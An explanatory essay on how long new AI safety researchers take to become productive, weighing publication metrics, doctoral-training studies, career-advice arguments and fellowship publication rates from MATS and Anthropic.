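# Time to research productivity and what it implies for AI safety training

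## What it means for a new researcher to be productive

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes AI alignment, which is the work of getting these systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Universities, charities and companies now train people for AI safety research. Time to productivity is the time from the start of that training to a specified milestone in the new researcher's work. Researchers have used publication records to measure parts of this period for scientists in general. For AI safety, most of the evidence comes from training programmes reporting on their own alumni.

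How long after starting training does a new researcher's work begin to matter? A funder needs an answer to choose between training a new researcher and paying an experienced one now, and a student needs one to choose between a doctorate and a fellowship (a full-time, mentored research programme lasting a few months). Some people answer in months and others in years, partly because they disagree about the facts, but often also because they have different milestones in mind.

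### Three milestones

The earliest milestone is first output, the first public paper or report with the newcomer as a main author. The next is research independence, when the newcomer can choose and lead a research direction without a mentor supplying it. The last is work that others build on, meaning they extend a result, adopt a method or tool, or change a decision because of it.

Ines, a hypothetical newcomer, is a software engineer who leaves her job for a three-month fellowship. In month 5 she posts a first-author report. A non-profit then hires her, and for two years she runs experiments on someone else's agenda. In month 32 she wins funding for her own research direction. The main paper from it comes out in month 40, and by month 54 two other groups are using its method. Her time to productivity is 5 months if the measure is a first-author report, 32 months if it is funding for her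 own direction, and 54 months if it is other groups using her work. Her influence on the field could also be dated to month 40, when the paper came out.

The milestones can also come in a different order. Other groups might have used the report from month 5, although her mentor had chosen the problem. A researcher can be useful before becoming independent. MATS, a fellowship that places newcomers with established AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical organisations mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. MATS nonetheless thought that training people who set agendas might be worth more to the field, and most of the technical organisations expected to value them more within two years. A funder who wants more people working on current projects can therefore reasonably measure time to first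 output, but one who hopes for new lines of research needs to use a later milestone.

### How researchers measure the milestones

Counting papers is the simplest method, and the date of the first paper is enough to measure time to first output. Raw counts are a poor way to compare the ability of researchers from different generations, though. According to *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018), researchers who began in 1950 published an average of 1.55 papers over ten years, while those who began in 2000 published 4.05. The later generations were also first authors much less often, so someone else led more of their papers.

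Author position gives some indication of how much a researcher contributed to a paper. In biomedical journals, the first author is normally the person who did most of the work and the last is often the senior scientist who takes responsibility for it, as *Authorship* explains, but conventions differ between disciplines. *Authority and Authorship* describes middle authors' contributions as variable and difficult to quantify, so a newcomer with six middle authorships may have done a great deal of work or very little.

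Independence is harder to measure than output. *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data* (van den Besselaar and Sandström, 2019) starts from the freedom to define a problem and choose how to attack it. The European Research Council, which funds early-career scientists, uses a rough test of whether the applicant has published without their doctoral supervisor as a co-author. Supervisors who know the rule can leave their names off papers, and some applicants listed papers co-authored with a co-supervisor instead. The paper proposes two other measures. The first is how central the old supervisor still is in the researcher's co-author network, and whether the supervisor belongs to just one cluster of it. The second is how much of the researcher's work lies outside the areas where the supervisor has been active. The co-author measure fails in fields where everyone signs every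 paper and in fields where people mostly write alone.

Citations are the usual evidence that others build on a researcher's work. Fields cite at very different rates and older papers have had longer to collect citations, so analysts normalise citation counts. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) gives the basic formula, which divides a paper's citations by the average for papers in the same field and year. A paper with 30 citations scores 3 if that average is 10.

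A related measure counts only hit papers, those in the top few per cent by citations for their field and year. The cut-off is a convention. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes versions at 1, 5 and 10 per cent, with citation thresholds set by field so that every field has the same share of hits. The 2019 study used 5 per cent and checked that its main results held at 1, 10 and 15. Ranking by percentile stops one famous paper from dominating an average, but *The Multidimensional Assessment of Scholarly Research Impact* (2014) notes that it can undervalue extraordinary cases. This is a serious drawback if a handful of papers account for most of a field's value.

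The remaining measure is later jobs and grants. These cover people whose work never becomes a paper, and a first independent grant is a fair sign of research independence. But they depend on what an employer or grant panel believed about the researcher. In the MATS interviews, hiring managers gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a trusted colleague's endorsement, than to publications. A job offer may therefore partly reflect who the newcomer's mentor was.

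### What these measures miss in AI safety

Much alignment research appears outside journals and conferences. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 68 per cent of respondents had published alignment research, and the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online discussion forum (45 per cent). Bibliographic databases generally omit such posts. MATS also followed up on a 2024 extension phase, in which scholars continued their projects for some months. It found that 75 per cent of them had published something, counting papers, forum posts and codebases, and that conferences had accepted 57 per cent of that work. On the simplest reading, only about 43 per cent of the scholars would have any output in a count of conference papers. Whether the other 32 per cent were productive depends on the quality of their posts and code, which a count does not measure.

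Research output is even harder to measure at AI companies. Their public work is easy to undercount. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How much of AI labs research is safety* noticed that a tally based on Anthropic's research page had apparently missed safety work that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment blog. Other work never becomes public. The organisations that MATS interviewed distinguished research at AI companies from implementation, which means turning a safety idea into part of a working product without making the product worse at other things. Outsiders cannot study implementation work, so a newcomer who does it well has no papers or citations to show for it.

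Citation measures that adjust for field also depend on how the field is defined. Suppose an alignment paper has 24 citations and, to use invented averages, papers from that year average 8 citations in AI safety and 40 in machine learning as a whole. Dividing by the average gives the paper a score of 3 within AI safety, which is a clear success, but 0.6 within machine learning, which is below average. All citation measures take time to become informative, so they are almost useless for judging someone who started eighteen months ago, and funders are often asking about such people.

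### Three traps in the numbers

Even a good measure gives the wrong answer when applied to the wrong group of people.

A selection effect is a difference in outcomes caused by who a programme admits rather than by what it does for them. For example, applicants to a fellowship might have a 70 per cent chance of publishing within two years if they have research experience and a 10 per cent chance if they don't, whether or not they are admitted. If the fellowship admits 80 experienced and 20 inexperienced applicants, we would expect 58 of them to publish. If it rejects 20 experienced and 80 inexperienced applicants, we would expect 22 of them to publish. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the fellowship raised the publication rate by 36 percentage points, even though it had no effect.

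In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned internal MATS analysis, application data moderately predicted which fellows went on to publish. Accuracy scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.78 across cohorts. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen fellow who published above one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The groups were small, and MATS tested the model on the same fellows it had used to build it, which inflates the scores. Applications predicted mentors' ratings less well, explaining between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation, depending on the cohort (MATS, 2026).

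Differences in follow-up time, the period over which people are tracked after training, cause a different error. The same MATS publication analysis lists 26 of 42 fellows in the sixth cohort (62 per cent) as having published, but only 12 of 87 in the ninth (14 per cent). The sixth cohort had about two years to publish and the ninth about six months, so the drop is not evidence of decline. The true gap is wider, because MATS counts each fellow under the last stage they attended, and the 42 exclude another 33 sixth-cohort fellows who went on to an extension phase. Of those 33, 31 published, which brings the sixth cohort's total to 57 of 75, or 76 per cent.

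Survival analysis is a standard way to correct for newcomers who started too recently to have been followed for the full period. Suppose 50 newcomers started two years ago and another 50 started six months ago. Five people in each group publish within six months, and 27 of the remaining 45 in the older group publish by month 24. The raw rate is 37 of 100. The corrected calculation multiplies the chance of not publishing in the first six months (0.9) by the chance that someone who has not yet published will still not do so by month 24 (0.4). The result is 0.36, so an estimated 64 per cent publish within two years. This assumes that the recent group will go on to behave like the older one, which is doubtful if the programme has since doubled in size or changed whom it admits.

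The third trap is survivorship bias, which here means judging all research careers by the ones that lasted. Suppose 100 people enter a field and half have left after eight years. Of the 50 who remain, 20 have written a hit paper; of the 50 who left, 2 had. Someone who studies only those who remain would estimate a 40 per cent chance of a hit. The right figure for a person starting today is 22 per cent, because nobody knows yet whether they will stay.

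Losing half of new researchers is realistic. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) followed 142,776 scientists in 38 countries who first published in 2000, and found that about a third had stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten. Less productive researchers also tend to be more likely to leave. Among researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that those one standard deviation more productive before 2013 had 0.45 times the odds of no longer publishing there afterwards.

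A measure of new researchers' productivity should count everybody who started, including those who never published. *Measuring Metrics* (2015) did roughly this by including all 922 people who earned an American doctorate in astronomy over five years, whether or not they published. Twelve per cent of them accounted for half of the group's early-career impact.

In AI safety the bias can also run the other way. Kwiek and Szymula define leaving science as ceasing to publish, so a researcher whom an AI company hires for unpublished safety work would count as having left, perhaps just when her work became most useful. Surveys can also be biased, because people choose whether to answer. Only 46 per cent of eligible alumni completed the 2024 MATS survey, and 68 per cent of those respondents had published. The true rate among all eligible alumni could be anywhere from 31 per cent, if none of the others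 had published, to 85 per cent, if all of them had.

### Routes into alignment research

People enter the field in four main ways, and often combine them. One is independent study, through reading, online courses and self-directed projects, usually written up as forum posts. Anyone can start, but there is no mentor and often no income. The supervisor test for independence also doesn't work for this group, because someone who has never had a supervisor passes it from the start.

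Moving directly into a job suits people who already have a strong research or engineering record. The organisations in the MATS interviews had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they preferred candidates who needed little supervision. AI companies mostly filled implementation roles with their own engineers.

Fellowships offer a few months of the supervision that employers cannot spare, and their supporters argue that fellows contribute within that time. Places are scarce, with about 2,200 people applying for roughly 120 at MATS in summer 2026. A doctorate gives several years of supervision and produces papers, which makes it by far the easiest route for bibliometricians to study. Students mostly work on projects that their supervisors designed, so they tend to become independent researchers after the degree, if at all.

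Because people combine routes, the starting point for measuring time to productivity needs to be chosen as carefully as the end point. In the 2024 survey, a fifth of the respondents held a doctorate and two-fifths had a master's degree. Suppose someone spends five years on a physics doctorate, joins a three-month fellowship and publishes an alignment paper two months after it ends. That person took five months counting from the start of the fellowship, or nearly five and a half years counting from the start of the doctorate.

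## The view that it takes years, and the evidence from doctoral training

People who say it takes years to become productive usually mean becoming an independent researcher. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate, makes a detailed case for this view in arguing that more newcomers should consider a doctorate. He thinks it typically takes about five years to become a research lead, meaning someone who comes up with research ideas, discards the weak ones and decides what to do when results arrive. This is close to research independence, though he also expects leads to eventually supervise junior researchers.

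His figure of five years applies only to people who want to set their own research direction. He thinks someone who wants to be a strong engineer on an empirical team will learn faster by joining one, and that a doctorate is of limited use for communications, project management or operations.

### Why judging ideas might take years

Gleave's argument is based on how people learn to tell good research ideas from bad ones. A programmer or mathematician may already be able to run experiments or write proofs, but choosing which idea to pursue is harder to practise because feedback comes slowly. Testing one idea can easily take six months, so a newcomer who works alone and learns only from finished projects gets feedback on about ten ideas in five years. An experienced mentor can often tell straight away whether an idea is promising, so a newcomer who brings one new idea to a meeting every week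 gets feedback on about 250 in the same period.

The mentor also explains the reasons behind each verdict. Gleave advises students to learn to predict the judgement of as many good researchers as they can, including postdocs and senior students. At some point a student will begin to disagree with the supervisor, which Gleave takes as a sign that the student is on the way to becoming a lead.

This arithmetic counts against the view that training takes years. If learning depends on the number of verdicts, a mentor who met a newcomer every working day could supply 250 in a year, and the five years would mostly reflect how busy mentors are. Someone could accept everything Gleave says about feedback and still think mentored newcomers can contribute within months. His best answer would be that a mentor's verdict is only a prediction, that the student finds out whether it was right only when somebody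 does the work, and that nobody can speed up that work very much.

Gleave thinks the alternatives to a doctorate offer less of this practice. Independent researchers usually have no mentor. He considers this a modest drawback in areas where experiments give quick results, such as mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a neural network works internally), and a much larger one elsewhere. Employees at AI companies often work on agendas their managers set, so they get better at carrying out research but don't learn to choose it. Many non-profits also have fixed agendas, and their staff may be too junior to teach. A doctorate offers three to five years of funding, which is enough time to try at least two ambitious ideas, and a supervisor who benefits from the student's success.

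He adds that most research leads at AI companies seem to have doctorates. This is weak evidence, since companies may prefer to hire and promote people with them. It also leaves out everyone who finished a doctorate and did not become a lead.

Gleave also says that people in AI safety who have neither done a doctorate nor worked closely with an experienced researcher often leave out baselines, repeated runs and confidence intervals. A baseline is a simple method to compare a new one against. Repeated runs show how much a result changes by chance, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. If a new training method cuts a model's rate of deceptive answers from 20 to 15 per cent in one run, but repeating the run with a different random starting point moves the rate by 6 points either way, the improvement may be an accident. These omissions can make a newcomer's first output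 worthless, even if it appears quickly. But a good mentor could teach these habits in weeks, so Gleave's claim supports the case for supervision more than the case for five years of it.

One critic told Gleave that many doctoral programmes teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud. Gleave agreed with much of this and urged applicants to ask a supervisor's current students hard questions before accepting a place. He still thought most people he had seen train under flawed supervisors had become good researchers. He acknowledged that he couldn't say how they would have done otherwise, because admissions may have selected people who would have succeeded anyway.

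That is the selection effect again, and Gleave argues from experience, not from data that could rule it out. Research on doctoral training can test parts of the argument, although most of the students were not studying AI.

### What doctoral students produce while they train

*On the shoulders of students?* (Larivière, 2012) studied all 27,393 students enrolled in a doctoral programme in Quebec between 2000 and 2007. Larivière matched their names to the author names on papers with a Quebec address in the Web of Science, a large database of journal articles. The database held only authors' initials at the time, so the first attempt produced 313,367 matches, most of them false. Automatic rules and manual checks reduced these to 31,738. The results cover papers that students published while enrolled or within a year of leaving.

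| Field | University papers with a doctoral student as an author | Students with at least one paper | Citations compared with other Quebec papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | about 30% | 63% | lower |
| Natural sciences and engineering | about 30% | 40% | higher |
| Social sciences | 19% | 10% | lower |
| Arts and humanities | 13% | 4% | lower |

In the sciences, a large minority or a majority of doctoral students publish before they finish. Health students were almost as likely as their professors to have published at least one paper in the period, and students in natural sciences and engineering were half as likely as theirs.

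These figures are weaker evidence of how much the students contributed, because Larivière counted a paper whatever the student's position in the author list. Papers with a student author had 18.9 authors on average, against 9.8 for other papers, mainly because of physics. If every paper with a student author had five authors, only one of them a student, and the authors shared the credit equally, students would appear on 30 per cent of all papers but earn 6 per cent of the credit. In an earlier study of a German medical faculty, which Larivière cites, students were the first authors of slightly less than half the papers they had signed.

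The 40 per cent figure for natural sciences and engineering is probably too low for two other reasons. The 27,393 students include people who enrolled near the end of the period and had little time to publish. The Web of Science also covers conference papers poorly, and computer scientists rely on them heavily. Larivière also reviews a 1996 survey of more than 9,000 American doctoral students who had completed at least a year. It avoided the coverage problem by asking students directly what they had published. Among engineering students, 47 per cent had published a journal article and 66 per cent had published something, including conference papers and book chapters.

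Most of these students worked on problems that someone else had helped choose. Larivière cites a small survey of 104 respondents in Quebec, in which supervisors had helped define the research project in more than 92 per cent of cases, and in 95 per cent of cases in applied sciences and engineering. Early papers are therefore poor evidence of independence, though they are good evidence of first output.

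In natural sciences and engineering, papers with student authors received more citations than other Quebec papers, so they were more than exercises. Larivière suggests that empirical work rewards technical skill and curiosity, which students tend to have, while theoretical work may need more maturity and a better knowledge of earlier research. If he is right, newcomers to alignment could do useful experiments well before they could do useful conceptual work. But he did not test this explanation, and the student papers also had larger teams, which may have raised their citation counts.

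Among 6,596 doctoral students who began between 2000 and 2002, those who had finished by the end of 2007 had published more papers than those who had not, in every field. Larivière also looked at 2,319 students who graduated in 2003 or 2004. In health and in natural sciences and engineering, those who had published more before graduating tended to publish more afterwards. He attributes this to students being drawn into a research community, but accepts that his data cannot establish the direction of cause. A talented student would publish early, graduate and go on publishing even without the community's help. Theses made up of published articles, which are common in the sciences, would also link publishing to finishing.

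### How unequal output is after the degree

Most people with a doctorate in economics publish very little, which suggests that five years of training does not reliably produce independent researchers.

Conley and Onder (2014), in *The Research Productivity of New PhDs in Economics*, studied people who graduated from North American programmes between 1986 and 2000. The sample was 14,300 people from 154 institutions, according to an article from The Economist reposted as *The productivity of PhDs* (2014). Conley and Onder measured what each person had published by six years after graduating. Their unit was one paper in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, and a paper in a less prestigious journal counted as a fraction of a unit. Across the top ten departments combined, the median graduate had published less than 0.03 units, which is close to nothing.

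The best graduates published far more than the median graduate. In an earlier working paper, *An Empirical Guide to Hiring Assistant Professors in Economics*, the same two economists found that a graduate's rank within the class predicted later output as well as the department's rank did. The best graduate of the University of Toronto in a given year published about as much as the third-best from Berkeley or Yale. They concluded, in a passage quoted in *Research Productivity of Economics PhDs*, that only the top 10 to 20 per cent of a typical class were likely to build a record that might earn tenure (a permanent post) at a medium-level research university.

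This makes training expensive for a funder. If 100 people each spend five years on a doctorate and 10 to 20 of them reach that standard, each success takes 25 to 50 years of training. The net cost is lower, because students do some useful work while they train and many who fall short of the standard go on to valuable jobs outside research. But it is still much higher than the cost of the five years that a successful researcher would report.

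Conley and Onder take their results to mean that even the top departments are not training most of their students well. Poor training is one possible explanation, but many economics graduates go into consulting, finance or government, where they have little reason to publish. A few exceptionally able students in each class would produce much the same pattern, however good the teaching was.

A less demanding measure gives a less bleak picture. *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2025) counts papers in 137 influential journals by roughly 8,000 economics graduates of eight elite American universities. Depending on the university, between 38 and 58 per cent of those from economics departments published at least one such paper within six years. Of the whole group, which included graduates of related programmes such as business and public policy, fewer than 60 per cent ever did. The share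 publishing in these journals in any one year rose after the degree and peaked at about 25 per cent in the sixth year.

The timing of that peak may depend on tenure deadlines and publication delays as well as on how long economists take to learn their trade. Many American academics receive a tenure decision in their seventh year, which gives them a strong reason to publish before then, and economics journals have become slower to review papers. A field with faster publication and no tenure deadline could peak at a different time even if its researchers learned at the same speed.

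Angrist and Diederichs also compared graduating classes over time. Elite programmes became more selective and their funding more generous, but graduates' output hardly changed after 1989. Classes from about 2007 onwards published modestly more papers in the six most prestigious journals. The two economists speculate that longer doctorates might be responsible, which would suggest that extra years help.

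### Whether better teachers cause better careers

Gleave thinks that where a student trains matters enormously, because students learn less from mediocre researchers. Graduates of strong departments do have better careers, but that could be another selection effect. Separating the two explanations requires a case in which a department's quality changed for reasons unrelated to its students.

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) studies the dismissal of mathematics professors in Nazi Germany. In April 1933 the government passed a law that it used to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, including universities. In 1933 and 1934 it dismissed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors, or 18.3 per cent. Those 41 had produced 47 per cent of the work published by all 224, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors and Berlin lost 5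 of 13, while Hamburg and the University of Munich lost none.

Waldinger collected records on all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by the citations to papers they had published in top journals between 1925 and 1932, divided by eight to give a yearly figure. He measured a department's quality by the average score of its professors. The dismissals could not distort the scores, because he used only papers published before them.

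Waldinger then compared how students' outcomes changed at departments that lost professors and at departments that did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of students publishing their thesis in a top journal fell from 40 to 24 per cent at a department with dismissals, and from 20 to 16 per cent at one without. Judging by the second department, the share would have fallen by 4 percentage points anyway, which leaves 12 points to attribute to the dismissals. If the dismissals had lowered the department's quality score by 1.5 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between departments), the effect would be 8 points per standard deviation. Waldinger's model does this for all 33 departments at once, while allowing for changes in the number of students per professor.

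| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of one standard deviation higher faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published thesis in a top journal | 24.1% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 18.7% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any lifetime citations | 29.9% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is very large, at more than half the average. The effects lasted for decades, since some of these careers continued into the 1980s.

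The method works only if the two groups of departments were on similar paths before 1933, and Waldinger reports several checks that support this. His results also held when he excluded Jewish students, whom the government was persecuting at the same time. But he measured the average quality of a department's professors, so the effects may come from supervisors, lecturers or the general standard of discussion. Some students also lost a supervisor partway through a thesis, and the disruption could have harmed them even if an equally good professor had taken over. Times Higher Education, reporting on the study, said that the students of highly cited professors suffered most in their careers, which either the loss of a good professor or the disruption could explain.

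*Peer Effects in Science*, which used the same dismissals, looked at established scientists. The quality of the local department made no difference to professors' productivity, although the quality of their co-authors did. The suggested reason is that young researchers, unlike professors, do not yet have a professional network outside their university. This fits Gleave's view that the people around a researcher matter most at the start.

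Angrist and Diederichs found less support for the influence of supervisors. Students whose supervisors were in the top 10 per cent for research output published about 0.7 more papers in the six years after graduating, and students tended to do well if their supervisor's earlier students had. But these links became much weaker when the two economists looked at whole universities, where a change in the number of prolific supervisors should have changed the average student's output. Angrist and Diederichs concluded that successful supervisors may mostly attract students who are likely to succeed. The evidence of a real effect was strongest for the supervisor's own research output, and writing papers with a supervisor had no effect.

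The two studies disagree less than they seem to. All eight universities in the American data are elite, so a student there who misses out on a star supervisor still has excellent people nearby. The German departments ranged from Göttingen to places with two or three professors, and some lost half their staff within months. Getting any good mentor probably matters much more than replacing a good one with a famous one. If so, a newcomer to AI safety who has no supervisor would gain the most from finding one.

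None of these studies compared longer training with shorter training. They support Gleave's claim that newcomers learn from the researchers around them, but his estimate of five years remains a judgement based on experience.

### How much of the five years is a delay

In January 2023 Alex Lawsen, then a careers adviser at the charity 80,000 Hours, argued that a doctorate is more like an entry-level research job. His examples were Alex Turner's thesis and a paper by Collin Burns, who was only in the second year of his doctorate; both researchers work on AI alignment. Lawsen objected to a common way of using such estimates, which assumes that doctoral students are learning and not working, so a doctorate of five or six years delays a career by that long. He called this model "badly wrong".

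He acknowledged that the first year or two of an American-style doctorate often involves classes and does look like more school. He also noted that a student may not be able to work on alignment, and that universities have less access than companies to the most advanced AI models. He thought that anyone who might be able to go straight into their preferred work should find out before starting a doctorate.

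Skipping the doctorate does not save all the time it takes. Some careers require a doctorate, so taking a job instead is not a faster way into them. People who go straight into work also often spend their first couple of years learning the basics. If a student loses two years to classes and an employee loses one or two to learning on the job, the student loses at most one more year of useful work than the employee. This holds only if the student's research is on a relevant topic.

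Lawsen used forecasts from the website Metaculus to work out how much a full six-year delay would reduce the value of a career. At the time, forecasters gave a 41 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do a very wide range of intellectual work) would arrive after January 2029, and a 9 per cent chance that it already existed by the question's definition. If alignment research is useless once such AI arrives, the delayed career has 41/91, or 45 per cent, of its original value, so a doctorate would have to make the person's work about 2.2 times as valuable to be worth the delay.

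A shorter delay changes the result a lot. The same forecasts gave a 25 per cent chance of arrival before August 2024, nineteen months later. A nineteen-month delay would leave 75/91, or 82 per cent, of the value, so the doctorate would need to improve the person's work by only a factor of 1.2. Lawsen warned against taking the forecasts literally, and a newcomer today would need current ones. One commenter still thought he had understated the role of timing, arguing that forecast arrival dates had moved closer and that fewer people should therefore take doctorates than before.

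How much of Gleave's five years survives depends on the milestone.

The evidence supports perhaps two or three years to first output. If the American survey respondents were spread evenly between the end of their first year and the end of their fifth, the average respondent was three years in. Since 47 per cent of engineering students had published a journal article, the typical student's first article would come a little after year three. Sixty-six per cent had published something, which suggests that the typical first publication of any kind comes between years two and three. These rough estimates ignore people who had already dropped out and include papers on which the student was a minor author, so first output in the strict sense comes later.

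Research independence still takes nearly all of the five years. Lawsen's point that students do real work is true, but it doesn't shorten this period, because they do most of that work on problems their supervisors helped to choose. Gleave himself advises students to work on other people's ideas for the first year or two and then move towards their own, which would give them about three years of practice at choosing problems. Five years may also be optimistic for the average entrant. In Larivière's data, only just over half of the science and health students who began between 2000 and 2002 had finished by the end of 2007, five to eight years after they started. Ines, the software engineer who won funding for her own direction in month 32, would be unusually quick.

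The length of a doctorate should be compared with how long the same person would take without one. Gleave expects that most people who try other routes will not become leads, in which case five years is time well spent. But if intensive mentoring could teach the same judgement in two years, the doctorate wastes three. No study described here can settle this, because none followed similar people along both routes.

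How long it takes to produce work that others build on depends on whose idea the work was. A student who joins a productive team can help produce such work during the doctorate, and the citation figures for Quebec's science students suggest that many do. Researchers who pursue their own direction must first become independent, then do the research, and then wait for other people to use it. Even if five years is right, that probably means seven or more from the start of the doctorate.

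All these reductions assume a doctorate on a relevant topic, so they don't apply to a physicist who entered alignment through a fellowship, however much they learned from their doctorate.

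## The view that mentored newcomers contribute within months

People who expect newcomers to contribute within months mostly mean a first output, or useful work on an agenda someone else has set. They argue that machine learning employers care little about degrees, that AI safety is young enough for a newcomer to read the main papers on a topic in weeks, and that many experiments are quick and cheap to run. If a mentor supplies a good problem, a capable programmer can start on it almost at once.

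### The argument against doctorates

Much of this case comes from *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who left a German doctorate in AI safety. The writer argues that employers want evidence that a person can do good work, and that a doctorate is only one way to produce it. The writer also points out that the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Their careers show that a doctorate isn't essential, but not that most people would do well without one.

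The former student also thinks a doctorate can be a poor place to learn. Projects last months or years, and students find out whether the work mattered only long after finishing it. They may see their supervisor once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert on their topic. Gleave also values quick feedback but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he compares a supervised student with someone working alone, whereas the former student compares one with an employee on a team, who usually gets more check-ins. Both accept that the quality of the mentor matters more than the type of institution.

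Another objection is that academics often choose the wrong problems. People inside an AI company hear which safety problems are urgent and can put a solution into use, while academics have to guess, and most of their papers change nothing. Academics also lack the computing power and the access to advanced models that some research requires. When a reader asked about computing power, the former student called it a medium-sized problem. Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, but then they need someone with a larger budget to try it at scale. Interpretability, benchmarks and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) need less computing power.

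These are good reasons to work close to the people who will use the research, but weaker reasons to expect quick results, because a fellowship paper can also go unread. Another reader replied that anyone who wants to do research should take a doctorate if they can get one, because it is the easiest research funding to get and students can do fellowships along the way. The former student concedes that doctoral places are often easier to get than jobs in AI safety, and that most people who try independent research struggle. The quick route is therefore open mainly to people accepted by a company, non-profit or fellowship.

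### Daniel Ziegler's six weeks

In *PhD or programming?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin and Harris (2018) present Daniel Ziegler as an example of a fast start. Ziegler took leave after two weeks from a machine learning doctorate at Stanford that might have taken six years. He later spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI, which hired him as a research engineer.

He prepared by practising the work he would do in the job. He and a housemate read one or two papers a day from a list of about 50 key papers in deep reinforcement learning, a way of training neural networks by rewarding good results. At that pace the list takes 25 to 50 days, so six weeks was roughly enough to cover the core of the subject. He also rebuilt a handful of the methods himself, sometimes coding for 12 hours a day until they worked.

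Ziegler already had a computer science degree from MIT and had done what he called strong undergraduate research, helping to prove that a file system would never lose data. Six weeks is how long it took a very good programmer to become employable in machine learning. That period ended with a job offer, which comes before any of the three milestones.

The job was to build and test prototypes of other researchers' ideas. Ziegler said he left Stanford partly because he had no vision of his own for safety research that would make a real difference. At OpenAI he could join a team with an existing agenda. Like Lawsen, he did not see a doctorate as purely a delay, since he would have hoped to do useful safety research during it.

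Catherine Olsson, who appeared on the same episode, had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience after three years and become a software engineer at OpenAI. She thought only some safety problems were ready for engineers. Her example of a ready problem was adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Researchers in that area agreed on the questions and the methods, so a competent newcomer could get to work. In other areas there was no agreed method, and progress needed highly productive researchers. This weakens the argument from the field's youth, because a newcomer to a young field has less to read but may also find no agreement on what a good experiment looks like.

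Ziegler and Olsson both expected that others could follow them, but they made that judgment in 2018, based on their own successes. At the time, OpenAI's safety team had about six people and had just opened a software engineering position that required no machine learning experience. Fellowships alone now attract thousands of applicants, so six weeks of preparation is probably no longer enough for most people.

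Neel Nanda, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind and has no doctorate, provides a less selective example. According to Wiblin, he has mentored 50 junior researchers, and seven of them (14 per cent) now work at major AI companies. That figure leaves out people who went to non-profits or universities, and some of the 50 may have started recently, but it is a better guide to the odds of getting such a job than two people who already had one.

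### What Anthropic's fellows publish

Fellowships provide better evidence than individual careers when their organisers count everyone who took part. Anthropic says that more than 200 fellows have joined its AI safety programme since early 2025, and that over 65 per cent of them have published work from their fellowship. The fellowship lasts four months and does not require a doctorate, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning.

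The figure used to be higher. In a recruitment notice for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic said that over 80 per cent of fellows in its "previous cohorts" had produced papers. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, a Built In article for jobseekers, attributes that figure to the first cohort alone. Anthropic doesn't explain the fall, but there are several plausible reasons for it.

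Follow-up time could explain the whole gap between a publication rate of 65 per cent and one of 80 per cent. Suppose exactly 200 fellows have taken part and 130 have published. If 38 of the 200 joined too recently to have published anything, the rate among the other 162 is 80 per cent. Anthropic runs several cohorts a year, so 38 recent fellows would not be surprising.

The programme has also changed since its first cohort, which Anthropic designed for 10 to 15 people over six months. Anthropic aimed for every fellow in that cohort to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. Later fellows have had only four months. Anthropic has also had to recruit more than ten times as many fellows and find mentors for them, which may have lowered the average quality of either group.

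Some of the fall may not be real. "Produced papers" and "published work" are different measures, since the first might include unpublished drafts and the second might include blog posts. The first cohort was also small. If it had 15 fellows, "over 80 per cent" means at least 13 of them, and 10 would have been 67 per cent, so three people could account for the whole difference.

Follow-up time and the shorter programme are the most likely explanations, because both would reduce the rate even if the later fellows were equally able. Either way, most fellows produce something public from a few months of full-time work. Anthropic does not say how many of the 65 per cent were main authors, so the share who have reached first output in the strict sense may be lower.

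### How many MATS fellows publish, and when

The publication counts for MATS allow a rough estimate of timing because they list each cohort separately. They come from analyses dated 10 May 2026, on a website that names no author or publisher. The analyses are almost certainly internal MATS work, because whoever wrote them had MATS's application records, mentors' evaluations and alumni surveys, and recommended changes to its autumn 2026 admissions. They read like working documents. For example, one table lists 12 published fellows in the ninth cohort and another lists 13.

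MATS programme numbers end in .0 for a main programme and .1 for its extension. The table below combines the two rows that MATS lists for each cohort, to cover everyone who started. MATS gives the follow-up times for the sixth and ninth cohorts. The other follow-up times are based on the assumption that cohorts began at equal intervals.

| Cohort | Approximate time to publish | Published, main programme only (.0) | Published, continued to extension (.1) | Published, whole cohort |
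|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 months | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 | 24 months | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 | 18 months | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 | 12 months | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9 | 6 months | 12 of 87 (14%) | none listed yet | 12 of 87 (14%) |

About 14 per cent of MATS fellows have published at six months, 59 per cent at a year and about 77 per cent at eighteen months, after which the share stops rising. If the cohorts were otherwise alike and the share rose steadily between six months and a year, half the fellows would have published by about month 11. MATS does not say whether it counts from the start or the end of the programme. If it counts from the end, the typical fellow publishes a little over a year after the first day.

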